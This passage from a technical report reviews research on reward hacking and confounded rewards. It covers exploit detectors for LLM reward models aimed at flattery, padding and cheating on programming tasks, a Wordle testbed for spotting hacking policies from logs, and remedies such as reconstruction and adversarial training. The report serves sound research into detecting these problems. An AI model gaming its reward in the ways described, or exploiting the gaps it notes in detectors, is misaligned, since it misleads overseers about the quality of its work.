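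The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. For genuine answers, the researchers use ones that people preferred, and check them against a ground-truth measure for the task. For exploits, they select the Hacker's answers with a high value of

$$S = (1-C)\,G.$$

Here $G$ measures how far the answer's reward exceeds that of the preferred answer. $C$ measures how closely the answer aligns, in the reward model's internal representation, with the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. A high $S$ therefore marks an answer that gained a lot of reward in an unusual way. As the Hacker finds new exploits, the Auditor trains on them, along with old ones it still misses.

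The tests covered flattery, padding and cheating on programming tasks. The researchers chose 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high predicted rewards. The reward model scored the two groups almost equally, at 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits. GPT-4, which saw only the text, gave them average scores of 0.78 and 0.34. The Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21, so the reward model's internal layer contained information that was missing from its final score.

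The Auditor had a false-positive rate of 4.4–6.8% and a false-negative rate of 5.2–8.6%, depending on the task. In another part of the study, its average AUC was only 0.82. These results can't come from the same test, because error rates that low imply an AUC of at least 0.85. The AUC of 0.82 is probably the safer guide to performance on less carefully selected answers.

An Auditor trained on flattery could also detect padding, and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75–0.77. Transfer between either of these and cheating on programming tasks was weaker, with an AUC of 0.55–0.62, not far above chance.

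Confounded preferences are harder to handle. If people's choices favoured tidy answers because tidy writers were also accurate, a tidy but inaccurate answer lies in the preferred direction. Its $C$ is high and its $S$ is low, so it may never enter the training set as an exploit. Beigi and colleagues tested part of this concern by selecting exploits that did lie in the preferred direction, and the AUC fell only to 0.79. But their genuine examples had still passed a ground-truth check, which teams working only from records lack. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not catch faults in the preference data.

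### Signs of hacking in game logs

Some teams have only logs of an old policy's decisions, with no reward model they can inspect and no known hacks. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, tests whether such logs can be used to detect that a new policy is hacking.

In Wordle, a player guesses a hidden word. Green marks a letter in the right place, and yellow marks a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word. The faulty proxy gave more reward for yellow than for green, while the true score rewarded solving the game quickly. The player was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, choosing among 156 words.

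Seven attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning on faulty proxies failed, and some of them made the model better at the game. The experimenter then trained models to hack by imitating a scripted player that collected yellow letters. One of them looked better than the model it was trained from when judged only by games solved (64.5% compared with 53.0%), but its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207 because it solved games so late.

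The logs contained 2,000 games. The logging policy picked a random word 15% of the time, so even its least likely words had a probability of about 0.001. If a new policy always plays such a word, importance weighting multiplies the game's weight by about 1,000 for that turn alone, so a few games soon have nearly all the weight.

The table shows two signals. The first is the effective sample size divided by the number of logged games, and the experimenter set a minimum of 0.05 for this ratio in advance. The second is the share of the new policy's choices that the logging policy would make almost only by random exploration.

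| New policy | True score against the starting model | Effective sample size | Share of unfamiliar choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained slightly differently | About the same | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Trained on the faulty proxy, did not hack | About the same | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Better player | Much higher | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Worse player | Lower | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Suspected hacker, later cleared | About the same | 0.00 | 0.12 |
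| Hacker, mild | Lower | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Hacker that solves more games | Lower | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Hacker, severe | Lower | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Importance weighting lost coverage for all three policies confirmed to be reward hacking, but also for the better player, whose true score was about twice that of the logging policy. The worse player passed the coverage check. A low effective sample size therefore showed only that a policy had diverged from the logged behavior.

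The share of unfamiliar choices was better at separating harmful policies from benign ones. It was at most 0.05 for the benign policies and at least 0.12 for the harmful ones. The exception was a policy that also reached 0.12 but had been cleared of hacking. The first test had flagged it by chance, and its true score barely changed in two repeat runs.

In a fairer comparison, the experimenter matched a reward-hacking policy with a benign one at a similar distance from the logs, measured by the variance of the importance weights. The experimenter tried six diagnostics, including effective sample size but not the share of unfamiliar choices. Several separated the two policies, but none met the preset criterion for responding more to hacking than to distance.

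The experiment used only one small model, one faulty proxy for all the hackers, and one random seed for the log-based estimates. The post presents the second signal as a candidate pattern that a hacker using familiar words might break, and it leaves open whether such a hacker can exist.

### False alarms and confounded records

The confounded ward records give a simple example of such a reward-hacking policy. Withholding treatment from everyone is the worst policy there, and treating everyone is the best. Doctors chose each action for half of the patients, so both policies have an effective sample size of 0.5 and neither ever makes an unfamiliar choice, so these two signals can't distinguish the best policy from the worst. The Wordle logs had no hidden confounder, because the experimenter knew the exact probability of every choice.

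A policy can improve on the doctors' decisions only by departing from them, so an alarm based on departure will often flag good policies. Such an alarm is a reason to evaluate the policy directly before using it, but a poor reason to reject it. Even accurate detectors raise many false alarms when hacks are rare. At the Auditor's error rates for programming tasks, if 1% of answers were exploits, only about one in seven flagged answers would be an exploit.

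The researchers developed these detectors in settings quite unlike a hospital database.

| Method | What it needs | Where its developers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Double rewriting (Reber and colleagues) | Scores for edited texts and a named feature | Language-model reward models and a sentiment classifier |
| Reward recovery (Beigi and colleagues) | Samples from before and after training, and known hacks | Language models trained online |
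| Adversarial auditing (Beigi and colleagues) | The reward model's internal layer, preference pairs and a ground-truth check | Language models trained online |
| Log signals (*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*) | Logs with known action probabilities | One small model playing Wordle |

None of these tests used observational records with a hidden confounder. The closest evidence comes from the feeding robot whose reward model's inputs left out the food and the grid worlds with planted correlations. Both used simulators where the researchers knew the true reward.

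Changing one feature is the easiest method to carry over. Analysts can alter the hospital code in a patient's record and check whether the predicted reward changes. If it does, the model may be using the code as a proxy for quality of care. The altered record needs to remain plausible, since changing one laboratory value while holding the rest fixed can describe a patient who could not exist.

In medicine, a randomised trial can serve as a test set without the spurious correlation, because it assigns treatment regardless of hidden severity. The ward's reward model would predict the trial's results badly, even though it predicts held-out records from the same ward well.

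## Does reconstructing the input reduce the exploitation?

Tests like these can reveal that a reward model relies on a spurious signal, but they don't change the model. One proposed remedy is to train the network to reconstruct its input as well as predict reward. This can reduce reliance on a shortcut if the input contains the feature that matters and ordinary training would have discarded it. It cannot correct for a confounder missing from the records. The clearest measurement of reduced reliance comes from matching images with captions. The main experiments with offline agents and reward models measured accuracy or estimated return, not reliance on shortcuts.

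### The combined loss

An encoder $g$ turns the input $x$ into a list of numbers, $z = g(x)$, which is the network's representation. A reward head $h$ predicts the reward from $z$ and the action, and a decoder $d$ tries to rebuild a target $t$ from $z$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(r - h(z,a))^2\big]}_{\text{reward error}} + \lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert t - d(z)\rVert^2\big]}_{\text{reconstruction error}}.$$

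The first term is the ordinary prediction error. Value-learning algorithms replace $r$ with $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, and reward models trained on preferences use the Bradley–Terry loss. The second term is the auxiliary objective, weighted by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$, nothing trains the encoder to keep information that doesn't help predict reward. Some teams instead train the encoder on reconstruction alone and then freeze it, so reward has no influence on what $z$ contains.

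The agent does not use the decoder when it acts, so reconstruction can affect its choices only by changing $z$. The second term does not determine which parts of $z$ the reward head will use.

The decoder's target $t$ can be the raw input $x$, such as an image or a patient's measurements, in which case every pixel counts equally, however little it matters. The target can also be another network's representation of the input, which leaves out any detail that network discards. Medical studies often use the next observation, so the decoder predicts the patient's measurements a few hours later from $z$ and the action.

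Researchers use "autoencoder" for all of these. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025), for instance, describes its training as reconstruction, but the model is trained to predict the next observation. The encoders compress the current observation and the previous treatment into 64 numbers, which the decoder combines with the next treatment to make the prediction.

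### Why keeping more information might help

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives several reasons why networks use shortcuts even when the data contain the relevant features. The shortcut may be easier to learn. It may also predict better if the relevant features are noisier. A very large network may memorise the few examples where the shortcut fails instead of learning the relevant features.

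Reconstruction mainly addresses the first reason. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Bleeker, Hendriksen et al., 2024) reviews experiments in which several features predicted the label equally well and the network represented only the easiest one to detect. If that feature is spurious, the network lacks the information it would need to do better.

Suppose a chatbot's reward model measures accuracy perfectly, and tidiness equals accuracy in every training answer. Any weights on accuracy and tidiness that add up to 1 fit the data. Gradient descent on a linear model, starting from zero, finds the fit with the smallest weights. If the representation scales tidiness three times as large as accuracy, that fit attributes 90% of the reward to tidiness. A reconstruction objective that made both features equally prominent would reduce this to 50%.

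Reconstructing the input may help more later, when the reward head is trained on new comparisons. If the encoder has kept information about accuracy, which the head cannot use otherwise, a few comparisons between tidy, inaccurate answers and messy, accurate ones may be enough to shift the head's weight from tidiness to accuracy.

Predicting the next observation could also help by giving the agent partial information about a hidden confounder, such as frailty. A frail patient may respond to treatment more slowly than a sturdy one, so an encoder that reads the whole stay could learn to track frailty even though no column in the database records it.

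Reconstructing the input can work only for factors that last and have left traces before the decision. It may also fall short. On the ward, a severity score that was right for 90% of patients still led the learner to withhold treatment from everyone. The decoder is also biased, because it learns what followed each treatment in the records rather than what would follow if someone intervened to set the treatment.

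### Why the best predictor stays the same

If the encoder can retain the whole input, the model can minimize the reward error and the reconstruction error at the same time. The reward error is lowest when the model predicts $\mathbb{E}[R \mid x,a]$, so the best reward predictor is the same for every $\lambda$.

In the earlier two-feature example, the best weights remain 0.275 on measured accuracy and 0.652 on tidiness. The ward's records do not contain severity, so even a perfect reconstruction of them would still leave estimated survival at 0.542 with treatment and 0.85 without.

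This argument assumes unlimited data and training that reaches the minimum loss. In practice, many networks fit a finite data set about equally well, and reconstruction can help only by changing which of them training finds.

### What a narrow representation keeps

An encoder with little capacity must leave something out, so the two objectives can conflict. Suppose the encoder in the two-feature example passes on only one number, a weighted sum of measured accuracy and tidiness. The table compares an encoder trained on reward alone with encoders trained to reconstruct both features as closely as possible. In each case, the reward head learns from that one number.

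| Training of the encoder | Weight on measured accuracy | Weight on tidiness | Variance in true reward explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 0.28 | 0.65 | 86% |
| Reconstruction, original scales | 0.49 | 0.37 | 82% |
| Reconstruction, both features scaled to equal variance | 0.40 | 0.49 | 85% |
| Reconstruction, tidiness on a scale three times as large | 0.09 | 0.83 | 84% |

In the second row, reconstruction solves the problem, since an agent with a fixed amount of effort would now put all of it into accuracy. But accuracy gets the larger weight because its measurement noise adds to its variance, which is a poor reason. Reconstruction error depends on how much a feature varies, whatever the source. Once the designers change the units of tidiness, the same agent puts all its effort into tidiness, and accuracy gets even less credit than it did without reconstruction.

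A joint loss with a moderate $\lambda$ would give weights between the first row and one of the others. Whether reconstruction helps therefore depends on the scale and number of the input features, which are unrelated to what causes the reward. In photographs of waterbirds, for example, reconstruction can favor the misleading background because it usually fills more pixels than the bird.

### A planted shortcut in images and captions

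Bleeker and colleagues tested reconstruction by adding a shortcut to their training data. They trained models to match photographs with captions through contrastive training, which makes the representations of matching pairs similar and those of other pairs different. They gave each photograph its own number, drew the digits across the top of the image and added them to the end of its captions. A model could then match every pair by reading the number and ignoring the scene.

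They fine-tuned CLIP, a large model already trained on many images and captions, and trained a small model, VSE++, from scratch. The remedy, *latent target decoding*, adds a decoder that uses the caption's representation to reconstruct the one produced for the same caption by another language network, Sentence-BERT.

The table shows results on test data that does not contain the numbers. The score is the sum of six percentages, so its maximum is 600. Each percentage measures how often the right match appears among the top one, five or ten results in one of the two directions. The shortcut lowers the score, and the last column shows how much of that loss the remedy recovered.

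| Model and data set | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With numbers and reconstruction | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 26% |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 25% |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 67% |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 19% |

The small model learned almost nothing except the numbers, and reconstruction restored some of its ability to recognise scenes. All four models still did much worse than models trained without the shortcut. On test data that included the numbers, models trained with the ordinary loss scored perfectly, so a held-out test from the same source would not have revealed the problem.

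A control experiment supports the interpretation that the models relied on the shortcut. When the numbers appeared only in the images or only in the captions, and so could not help with matching, CLIP's scores did not fall and VSE++'s fell only slightly. The numbers therefore did little harm unless the models could use them for matching.

The experiment also shows why a gain in accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on the shortcut. In training data without the numbers, reconstruction raised the score of VSE++ by only 10.6 points on Flickr30k and 6.7 on MS-COCO, and did not improve CLIP's score. No one could have predicted from those results alone that VSE++ would gain 271 points on Flickr30k when the shortcut was present.

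Reconstruction did not always work better than the other remedy Bleeker and colleagues tried, *implicit feature modification*, which alters the features that the model currently uses to tell pairs apart. This recovered 55% of the performance CLIP had lost on Flickr30k and 26% on MS-COCO, but did not help VSE++. This may be because CLIP already had other features it could use, whereas VSE++ had to learn them.

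These conditions favour reconstruction. The scene was fully visible in the input and described in the caption, so a better solution was available without new information. The target also added outside knowledge, because Sentence-BERT had learned from other text which differences between sentences matter. In a hospital, the records may not contain the confounder, and there may be no pretrained network that represents it.

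### Agents that learn from images

An autoencoder can also lose the feature an agent needs. De Haan and colleagues' remedy for causal confusion starts with a β-VAE, an autoencoder whose loss encourages a simple representation with separate components. Other researchers later adapted the remedy to 27 Atari games, with the previous action shown in each image. They first trained policies on a fixed β-VAE, but these policies predicted the expert's actions no better than chance. They had to train the β-VAE to predict actions as well, and suggested that reconstruction may not capture the information needed to choose an action. The ball in Pong is a likely example, because it covers a handful of the 7,056 pixels in each image and leaving it out barely raises the reconstruction error.

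*Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019) avoids a frozen encoder by training the autoencoder and the agent together. For an image $o$ with representation $z$ and a decoder with weights $\theta$, the autoencoder's loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(o \mid z) + \lambda_z \lVert z\rVert^2 + \lambda_\theta \lVert\theta\rVert^2\big].$$

The first part measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the image, and the other two keep the representation and the decoder's weights small. The policy network's errors do not change the encoder's image-processing layers.

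The paper's aim, as its title indicates, is sample efficiency, which means learning a task from fewer trials. Reconstruction can help because every image provides thousands of values to predict, whereas the reward is a single number. But an agent that learns faster does not necessarily rely on better features. The paper's agent could also try actions and correct its errors from the results, which an offline agent cannot do.

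*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) criticises the whole approach. It argues that methods trained only to predict try to capture every predictable feature of an observation and do poorly on real images as a result. Its alternative builds on bisimulation, which treats two states as similar if they earn similar rewards and lead to similar states. A standard measure of the distance between states $i$ and $j$ under a given policy is

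$$D(i,j) = |r_i - r_j| + \gamma\, W(P_i, P_j),$$

where $W$ measures how far apart the two distributions of next states are, based on the same distance $D$. An encoder that preserves these distances can ignore passing clouds behind a robot, because they affect neither reward nor movement.

A distance that uses recorded rewards helps the encoder ignore irrelevant detail but not a spurious signal, because a confounded difference in reward increases the distance just as any other difference in reward does. If tidy answers have higher average rewards in the records, tidy and messy answers are far apart, and the encoder has to keep information about tidiness.

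### Representations of sepsis patients

Studies of sepsis treatment come closest to this report's setting, because their agents learn offline from what doctors did. *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Killian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared seven encoders on the records of 19,418 patients, with 33 measurements and 25 possible treatments. The encoders learned to predict the next observation, and an offline algorithm that avoids rare treatments then learned a policy from each representation. Killian and colleagues scored the policies on held-out patients using weighted importance sampling.

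The table shows each encoder's lowest prediction error and compares its best policy with that of a plain autoencoder, the only encoder without a memory of earlier observations.

| Encoder | Error in predicting the next observation | Estimated return of its policy |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled dynamics module | 0.465 | Lower |
| Basic recurrent network | 0.466 | Higher |
| Approximate information state | 0.468 | Higher |
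| ODE-RNN | 0.470 | Lower |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.480 | (baseline) |
| Neural controlled differential equation (CDE) | 0.489 | Much higher |
| Deep signature transform | 0.586 | Lower |

Better prediction did not lead to better policies. The most accurate encoder produced a worse policy than the plain autoencoder, while the second least accurate produced the best policy by far. Even the best encoders left almost half of the variation unexplained, measured after the researchers had scaled each measurement to a variance of 1. Making the representation larger than 64 numbers tended to increase the error.

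Killian and colleagues also checked whether the representations contained information about severity by comparing them with three standard severity scores calculated from recorded data. They found little correlation. This is worrying because a confounder that the database records becomes hidden again if the encoder drops it. A learner that sees only the representation could then make the same mistake as on the ward. The evidence is not conclusive because the study reports average correlations, and positive and negative correlations in different parts of a representation can cancel out.

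Killian and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded correlation with the severity scores. The representations then tracked severity, but they found no improvement in prediction or in the policies. In *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Sepsis*, Gao (2025) disputes the policy result, attributing it to unstable training of the CDE encoder, whose representations had led to the best policy in the earlier study. Gao proposes a rule for stopping training early. The reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death.

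| Training of the CDE encoder | Estimated return of the policy |
|---|---|
| With severity term, stopped early | 0.92 |
| Without severity term, stopped early | 0.64 |
| With severity term, stopped early, size of updates capped | 0.65 |
| With severity term, trained too long | 0.0000003 |

Gao concludes that severity scores improve the policies once training is stable, but the evidence is weak. Capping update size, a common precaution, lowered the estimated return about as much as removing the severity term did. Gao also chose the settings from a grid of 18,432 combinations by their estimated return and reports returns on the validation patients, so the best result is probably too high.

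Since 9.2% of patients in the records died, the doctors' average return was about 0.82 before any discounting. The policy without the severity term therefore appears to be worse than the doctors, as does the earlier work for which Gao quotes 0.775. The last row is probably a failure of the evaluation, because an average so close to zero would require almost equal numbers of survivors and deaths. More likely, hardly any patients received the treatments that the policy recommends.

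Both studies rely on importance weighting, which can give a policy a higher score for exploiting confounding. It gave the ward's worst policy the highest score, and in the experiments of Luo and colleagues it ranked random sepsis treatment above the doctors' treatment. A rise from 0.64 to 0.92 could mean that the policy treats patients better, or that it picks out patients who were likely to survive anyway. Neither study varied a confounder or measured how one affects the policy.

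A policy's estimated benefit can also depend on which of several reasonable representations a team uses. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to reduce 243 features to a smaller representation, then grouped patients into 60 states. Their policy for diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, had an estimated mortality of 5.7%, compared with 6.2% for clinicians. Its estimated gain was 1.03 points on a scale where survival earned 100 points and death lost 100.

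Lee and colleagues chose the state definition and the policy by testing many candidates on ten divisions of the data. When they removed one or both of these precautions, the worst-case gain fell to 0.45, −0.04 or −2.48, depending on which they removed. They acknowledge that confounding may remain.

### Reward models that also generate text

Reward models for chatbots usually start from a language model. Developers replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a new layer that outputs a score. Training this layer on preferences can distort what the language model had learned.

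Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep both layers and train them together on

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}.$$

The first loss is the Bradley–Terry loss. In the simplest version, the second is $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_c \mid x)\big)$, which makes the preferred answer $y_c$ more probable under the language model $\pi$. Because a language model generates an answer one word at a time, this second loss is more like predicting the next observation than rebuilding the input. Yang and colleagues motivate it by training a reward model against a policy optimized to find its flaws. They then relax the relationship between the reward model and the policy, so the derivation does not guarantee that the final method resists such a policy.

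The table shows the percentage of comparisons that a reward model with 2 billion parameters ranked correctly.

| Test | 400,000 training examples, ordinary | 400,000, with text loss | 40,000, ordinary | 40,000, with text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 72.1 | 73.2 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| HHH-Alignment | 73.4 | 79.8 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| MT-Bench | 71.2 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 73.0 |

The gains were largest on HHH-Alignment, which uses different prompts and answers from the training data. They were also larger with less training data. A model with 7 billion parameters gained 10.1 points on the benchmark RewardBench when trained on 40,000 comparisons, and 3.2 points when trained on 400,000. This pattern suggests that the text loss mainly reduces errors due to limited data. Bias from a hidden confounder is a different problem, because it would be just as large with ten times as many comparisons.

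Keeping the original representation was not enough. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that froze the language model and trained only a new scoring layer. With 400,000 examples, this version had the lowest accuracy on all three tests, including 63.8% on the training source. As with the β-VAE in Atari, a representation learned for another purpose did not suit the new task until training adapted it.

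A second experiment measured reward hacking more directly. The researchers treated a 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the entire preference data set, as the true reward and used it to label 20,000 comparisons for training other reward models. They then generated up to 405 answers to each prompt and kept the one that the model being tested scored highest. For 7-billion-parameter models, this raised the average true reward by about 1.5 when training included the text loss and by about 0.5 when it did not.

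The difference was clearer in reinforcement learning. With ordinary reward models, the true reward soon started to fall while the predicted reward kept rising, but with the text loss, both rose. The advantage remained when the researchers reversed a random 25% of the training labels.

This is good evidence that an auxiliary objective can reduce reward hacking caused by a poorly learned reward. We can learn little from it about confounding, because the true reward depended only on the prompt and answer, and the reward model received both. Random label errors, unlike confounded preferences, also do not favour any particular feature. Yang and colleagues suggest that the text loss prevents overfitting to spurious features, but their main experiments do not test this by changing a specific feature and measuring the effect on the score. Problems may remain, since on RewardBench's hard chat comparisons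 the text loss raised the smaller model's accuracy from 38.0% to 42.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines an offline learner, a known confounder and a measurement of how much the learner relies on the spurious signal. Researchers could combine all three in a simulated version of the ward. They could train the same network with several values of $\lambda$, then compare the survival it estimates with the true survival under its policy.

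Testing this would require at least two versions of the records. In the first, nothing would reveal severity, and the argument about the best predictor implies that reconstruction should make no systematic difference. The learner would still predict 0.85 and get 0.65. In the second, severity would show up in a few noisy measurements among many irrelevant ones. Reconstruction may or may not reduce the exploitation in this version, depending on how much the encoder can keep and how strongly each measurement varies. A gain only in the second version would show that reconstruction preserves recorded information about a confounder, as its supporters would expect, but can't replace information that was never recorded.

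### Reconstruction error as a penalty for unfamiliar actions

Offline learning also uses reconstruction to test whether an action is familiar. An autoencoder trained on recorded actions usually rebuilds similar actions well and unusual ones badly. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues, 2021) turns this error into a penalty on the agent's reward. This reverses the bonus that agents that learn by trial and error often receive for trying something new.

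Their autoencoder receives a state and an action, compresses them into 12 numbers and rebuilds the action with the help of the state. If $\hat a$ is the rebuilt action, the penalty is

$$b(s,a) = \beta\,\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2.$$

The obvious approach would be to subtract $b$ from the recorded rewards. That would achieve little, because every recorded action is familiar and has a penalty close to zero. The danger lies in the actions that the algorithm imagines taking next, so Rezaeifar and colleagues subtract the penalty there and train the value function towards

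$$r + \gamma\big[Q(s',a') - b(s',a')\big],$$

where $a'$ comes from the new policy. They also subtract it when the policy chooses its own actions.

On records of a simulated walking robot, the reconstruction error was mostly higher for random actions, actions taken from other states and recorded actions with added noise than for the recorded actions themselves. The error grew as more noise was added. Another measure of novelty, which works well for exploration in video games, barely separated these actions from the recorded ones.

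On the D4RL scale of 0 to 100, the agent averaged 50.3 on 12 walking and running data sets, while conservative Q-learning averaged 52.3 and plain imitation 25.0. On 12 data sets from a simulated robot hand, the agent averaged 42.6 and conservative Q-learning 40.3. The differences between the agent and conservative Q-learning are small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers also chose the strength of the penalty using simulator results, which a hospital could not do.

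The penalty depends on an imperfect autoencoder, and a policy that searches for high values may find unfamiliar actions that the autoencoder happens to reconstruct well. This is a particular concern for the walking robot, because each action is only six numbers and the autoencoder's 12-number representation has room to copy all of them. Only the extra term in the autoencoder's loss, which limits how much information passes through, discourages copying. Tien and colleagues saw a similar problem when their agents appeared to exploit a penalty estimated by a classifier.

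Even a perfect penalty of this kind would discourage only unfamiliar behaviour. It might have stopped the reaching robot from spinning at speeds absent from its training runs, but it would not change the learner's choice on the ward, where both actions are common.

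## Other remedies: removing information, worst-case bounds and new experiments

Reconstruction makes a network keep more of its input, while other training objectives make it discard features that might mislead it. Neither approach adds anything to the records, so neither can reveal a confounder that the records lack. The remaining remedies add something, such as human knowledge about what matters, an assumption about how bad the confounding could be, or fresh data. In the experiments, many remedies worked best when the training data included cases where the misleading correlation did not hold, and even a small share of such cases could help.

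### Making a reward model forget the user's goal

Some people use a chatbot to get help, while others test whether it refuses harmful requests. The user's goal affects both the prompts they write and the answers they prefer, so it is a confounder. A developer may want to predict how someone seeking help would rate replies to the prompts that testers write.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, simulated this problem with HH-RLHF, a public collection of rated chatbot answers. People judged one part of the collection for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. Earlier researchers had added artificial ratings, so every pair of answers had a rating under both goals. This let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar choose how often the type of prompt matched the user's goal in their 30,000 training examples.

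They compared three reward models, all of which received the user's goal as an input. The base model processes the text and the goal together. The two-headed model builds a representation of the text alone and passes it to a separate scoring network for each goal. The adversarial model adds another network, with weights $\phi$, that tries to guess the goal from the representation. Training solves

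$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\;\max_{\phi}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(\theta,w) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{goal}}(\theta,\phi),$$

where $\theta$ are the encoder's weights, $w$ are those of the two scoring networks, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{goal}}$ is the error of the guess. The guessing network reduces this error and the encoder increases it. The encoder should therefore drop whatever reveals the type of prompt, while keeping what it needs to predict ratings.

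The table shows accuracy on test cases where the type of prompt did not match the goal. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training examples where prompt and goal matched | Base | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no confounding) | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% (complete confounding) | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial model led the two-headed one by 0.8 points without confounding, when the text contained no information about the goal that could be removed. The lead grew to 2.7 points at 80% confounding, so removing information probably helped there. At 100% the lead disappeared. No user in that training set had rated a prompt of the other type, so the overlap condition failed and the ratings were compatible with many different preferences. The adversarial model still scored 68.4% on matched cases, so an ordinary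 held-out test would not have revealed the problem.

These results cover cases where the confounder is recorded. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that developers usually cannot observe users' goals, which makes the real problem harder.

### When forgetting recreates the confounder

The same idea can cause harm on a ward whose database includes severity. Treatment there depends heavily on severity, so a representation that can't be used to predict treatment must leave severity out. The learner then withholds treatment from everyone, just as it did when the database lacked severity. A weaker penalty would keep some information about severity, because severity also helps to predict survival, but it would also leave some of the difference between the groups.

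Researchers who predict the effects of treatments call such objectives *balancing*, because they are meant to make treated and untreated patients look alike in the representation. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of Balancing Strategy for Counterfactual Estimation on Time Series*, tested them on simulated cancer patients whose tumours change over time. The models they tested included the Causal Transformer and the Counterfactual Recurrent Network (CRN), each trained with and without its built-in balancing objective. The table shows the average error in predicting tumour size under treatments the patients did not receive.

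| Model and strength of treatment selection | One step ahead, balanced | One step ahead, not balanced | Five steps ahead, balanced | Five steps ahead, not balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Transformer, weak | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Causal Transformer, strong | 5.75 | 4.40 | 7.49 | 5.08 |
| CRN, weak | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| CRN, strong | 4.96 | 4.71 | 7.33 | 7.73 |

Balancing made almost no difference when selection was weak. When selection was strong, where balancing should help most, it usually increased the error, though results varied so much between runs that many of these differences could be noise. Balancing also did badly when the strength of selection changed between training and testing. When trained on strongly selected patients and tested on weakly selected ones, the Causal Transformer had a one-step error of 1.65 with balancing and 0.94 without.

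Huang and colleagues then trained a decoder to reconstruct the patients' recorded characteristics from each representation. Under strong selection, the decoder's error fell steadily for the unbalanced representation but never settled for the balanced one. Balancing also did not make the treatment groups look noticeably more alike, so the objective had apparently removed useful information without achieving its purpose. However, selection in these simulations depended on recorded characteristics, with no hidden confounders.

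### Splitting a representation in two

A more elaborate design separates information instead of discarding it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides a language model's representation of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. Its method, CausalRM, shares a name with the unrelated method for logged user feedback described earlier. The reward head receives only the causal part. An adversary learns to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, and the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. A decoder rebuilds the original representation from both parts, and two penalties limit how much information each part holds.

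The reasoning behind this design has a gap, because the losses sort features by whether they predict people's choices rather than whether they cause them. If tidy answers usually win, tidiness predicts people's choices, so the adversary pushes it out of the non-causal part. The decoder still needs it, so it has to go in the causal part, which determines the reward. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal part can be recovered under further conditions on how the features vary, but they acknowledge that finding causes from observational preferences remains an open problem in general.

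The method nevertheless did well when Yang and colleagues added a spurious cue to the training data. They put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a set of dialogues. In the test pairs, 30% of both the better and the worse answers had the phrase. An ordinary reward model ranked 59.2% of these pairs correctly, 11.4 points lower than when it was trained and tested without the phrase. The factored model ranked 70.6% correctly, 1.7 points lower than without the phrase.

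The next table shows the results of removing parts of the method. "New sources" are data sets that supplied no training examples.

| Version | Mathematics, same source | Mathematics, new sources | Planted phrase, same source | Planted phrase, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |
| No reconstruction | 68.5% | 83.1% | 70.2% | 58.6% |
| No adversary | 67.0% | 81.5% | 67.3% | 57.2% |
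| One undivided representation | 66.1% | 82.5% | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| No limits on information | 60.4% | 74.6% | 46.0% | 48.0% |

Reconstruction contributed 0.4 to 2.6 points, less than the adversary did in every column. The parts also depend on one another. Without the adversary, the model did worse on new mathematics sources than an ordinary reward model, which ranked 83.0% of pairs correctly.

It is unclear why the complete method resists a phrase that predicts the winner so well. Removing only the limit on information reaching the reward head reduced performance on the same-source phrase test by only 0.5 points, so that limit does not seem to explain the resistance. The benefit carried over to training. A language model trained with the factored reward solved 74.0% of mathematics problems from the training sources, compared with 67.8% for one trained with the ordinary reward. The study does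 not cover a hidden confounder, because people's preferences in these tests depended on text that the reward model could read.

### Rewriting the answers

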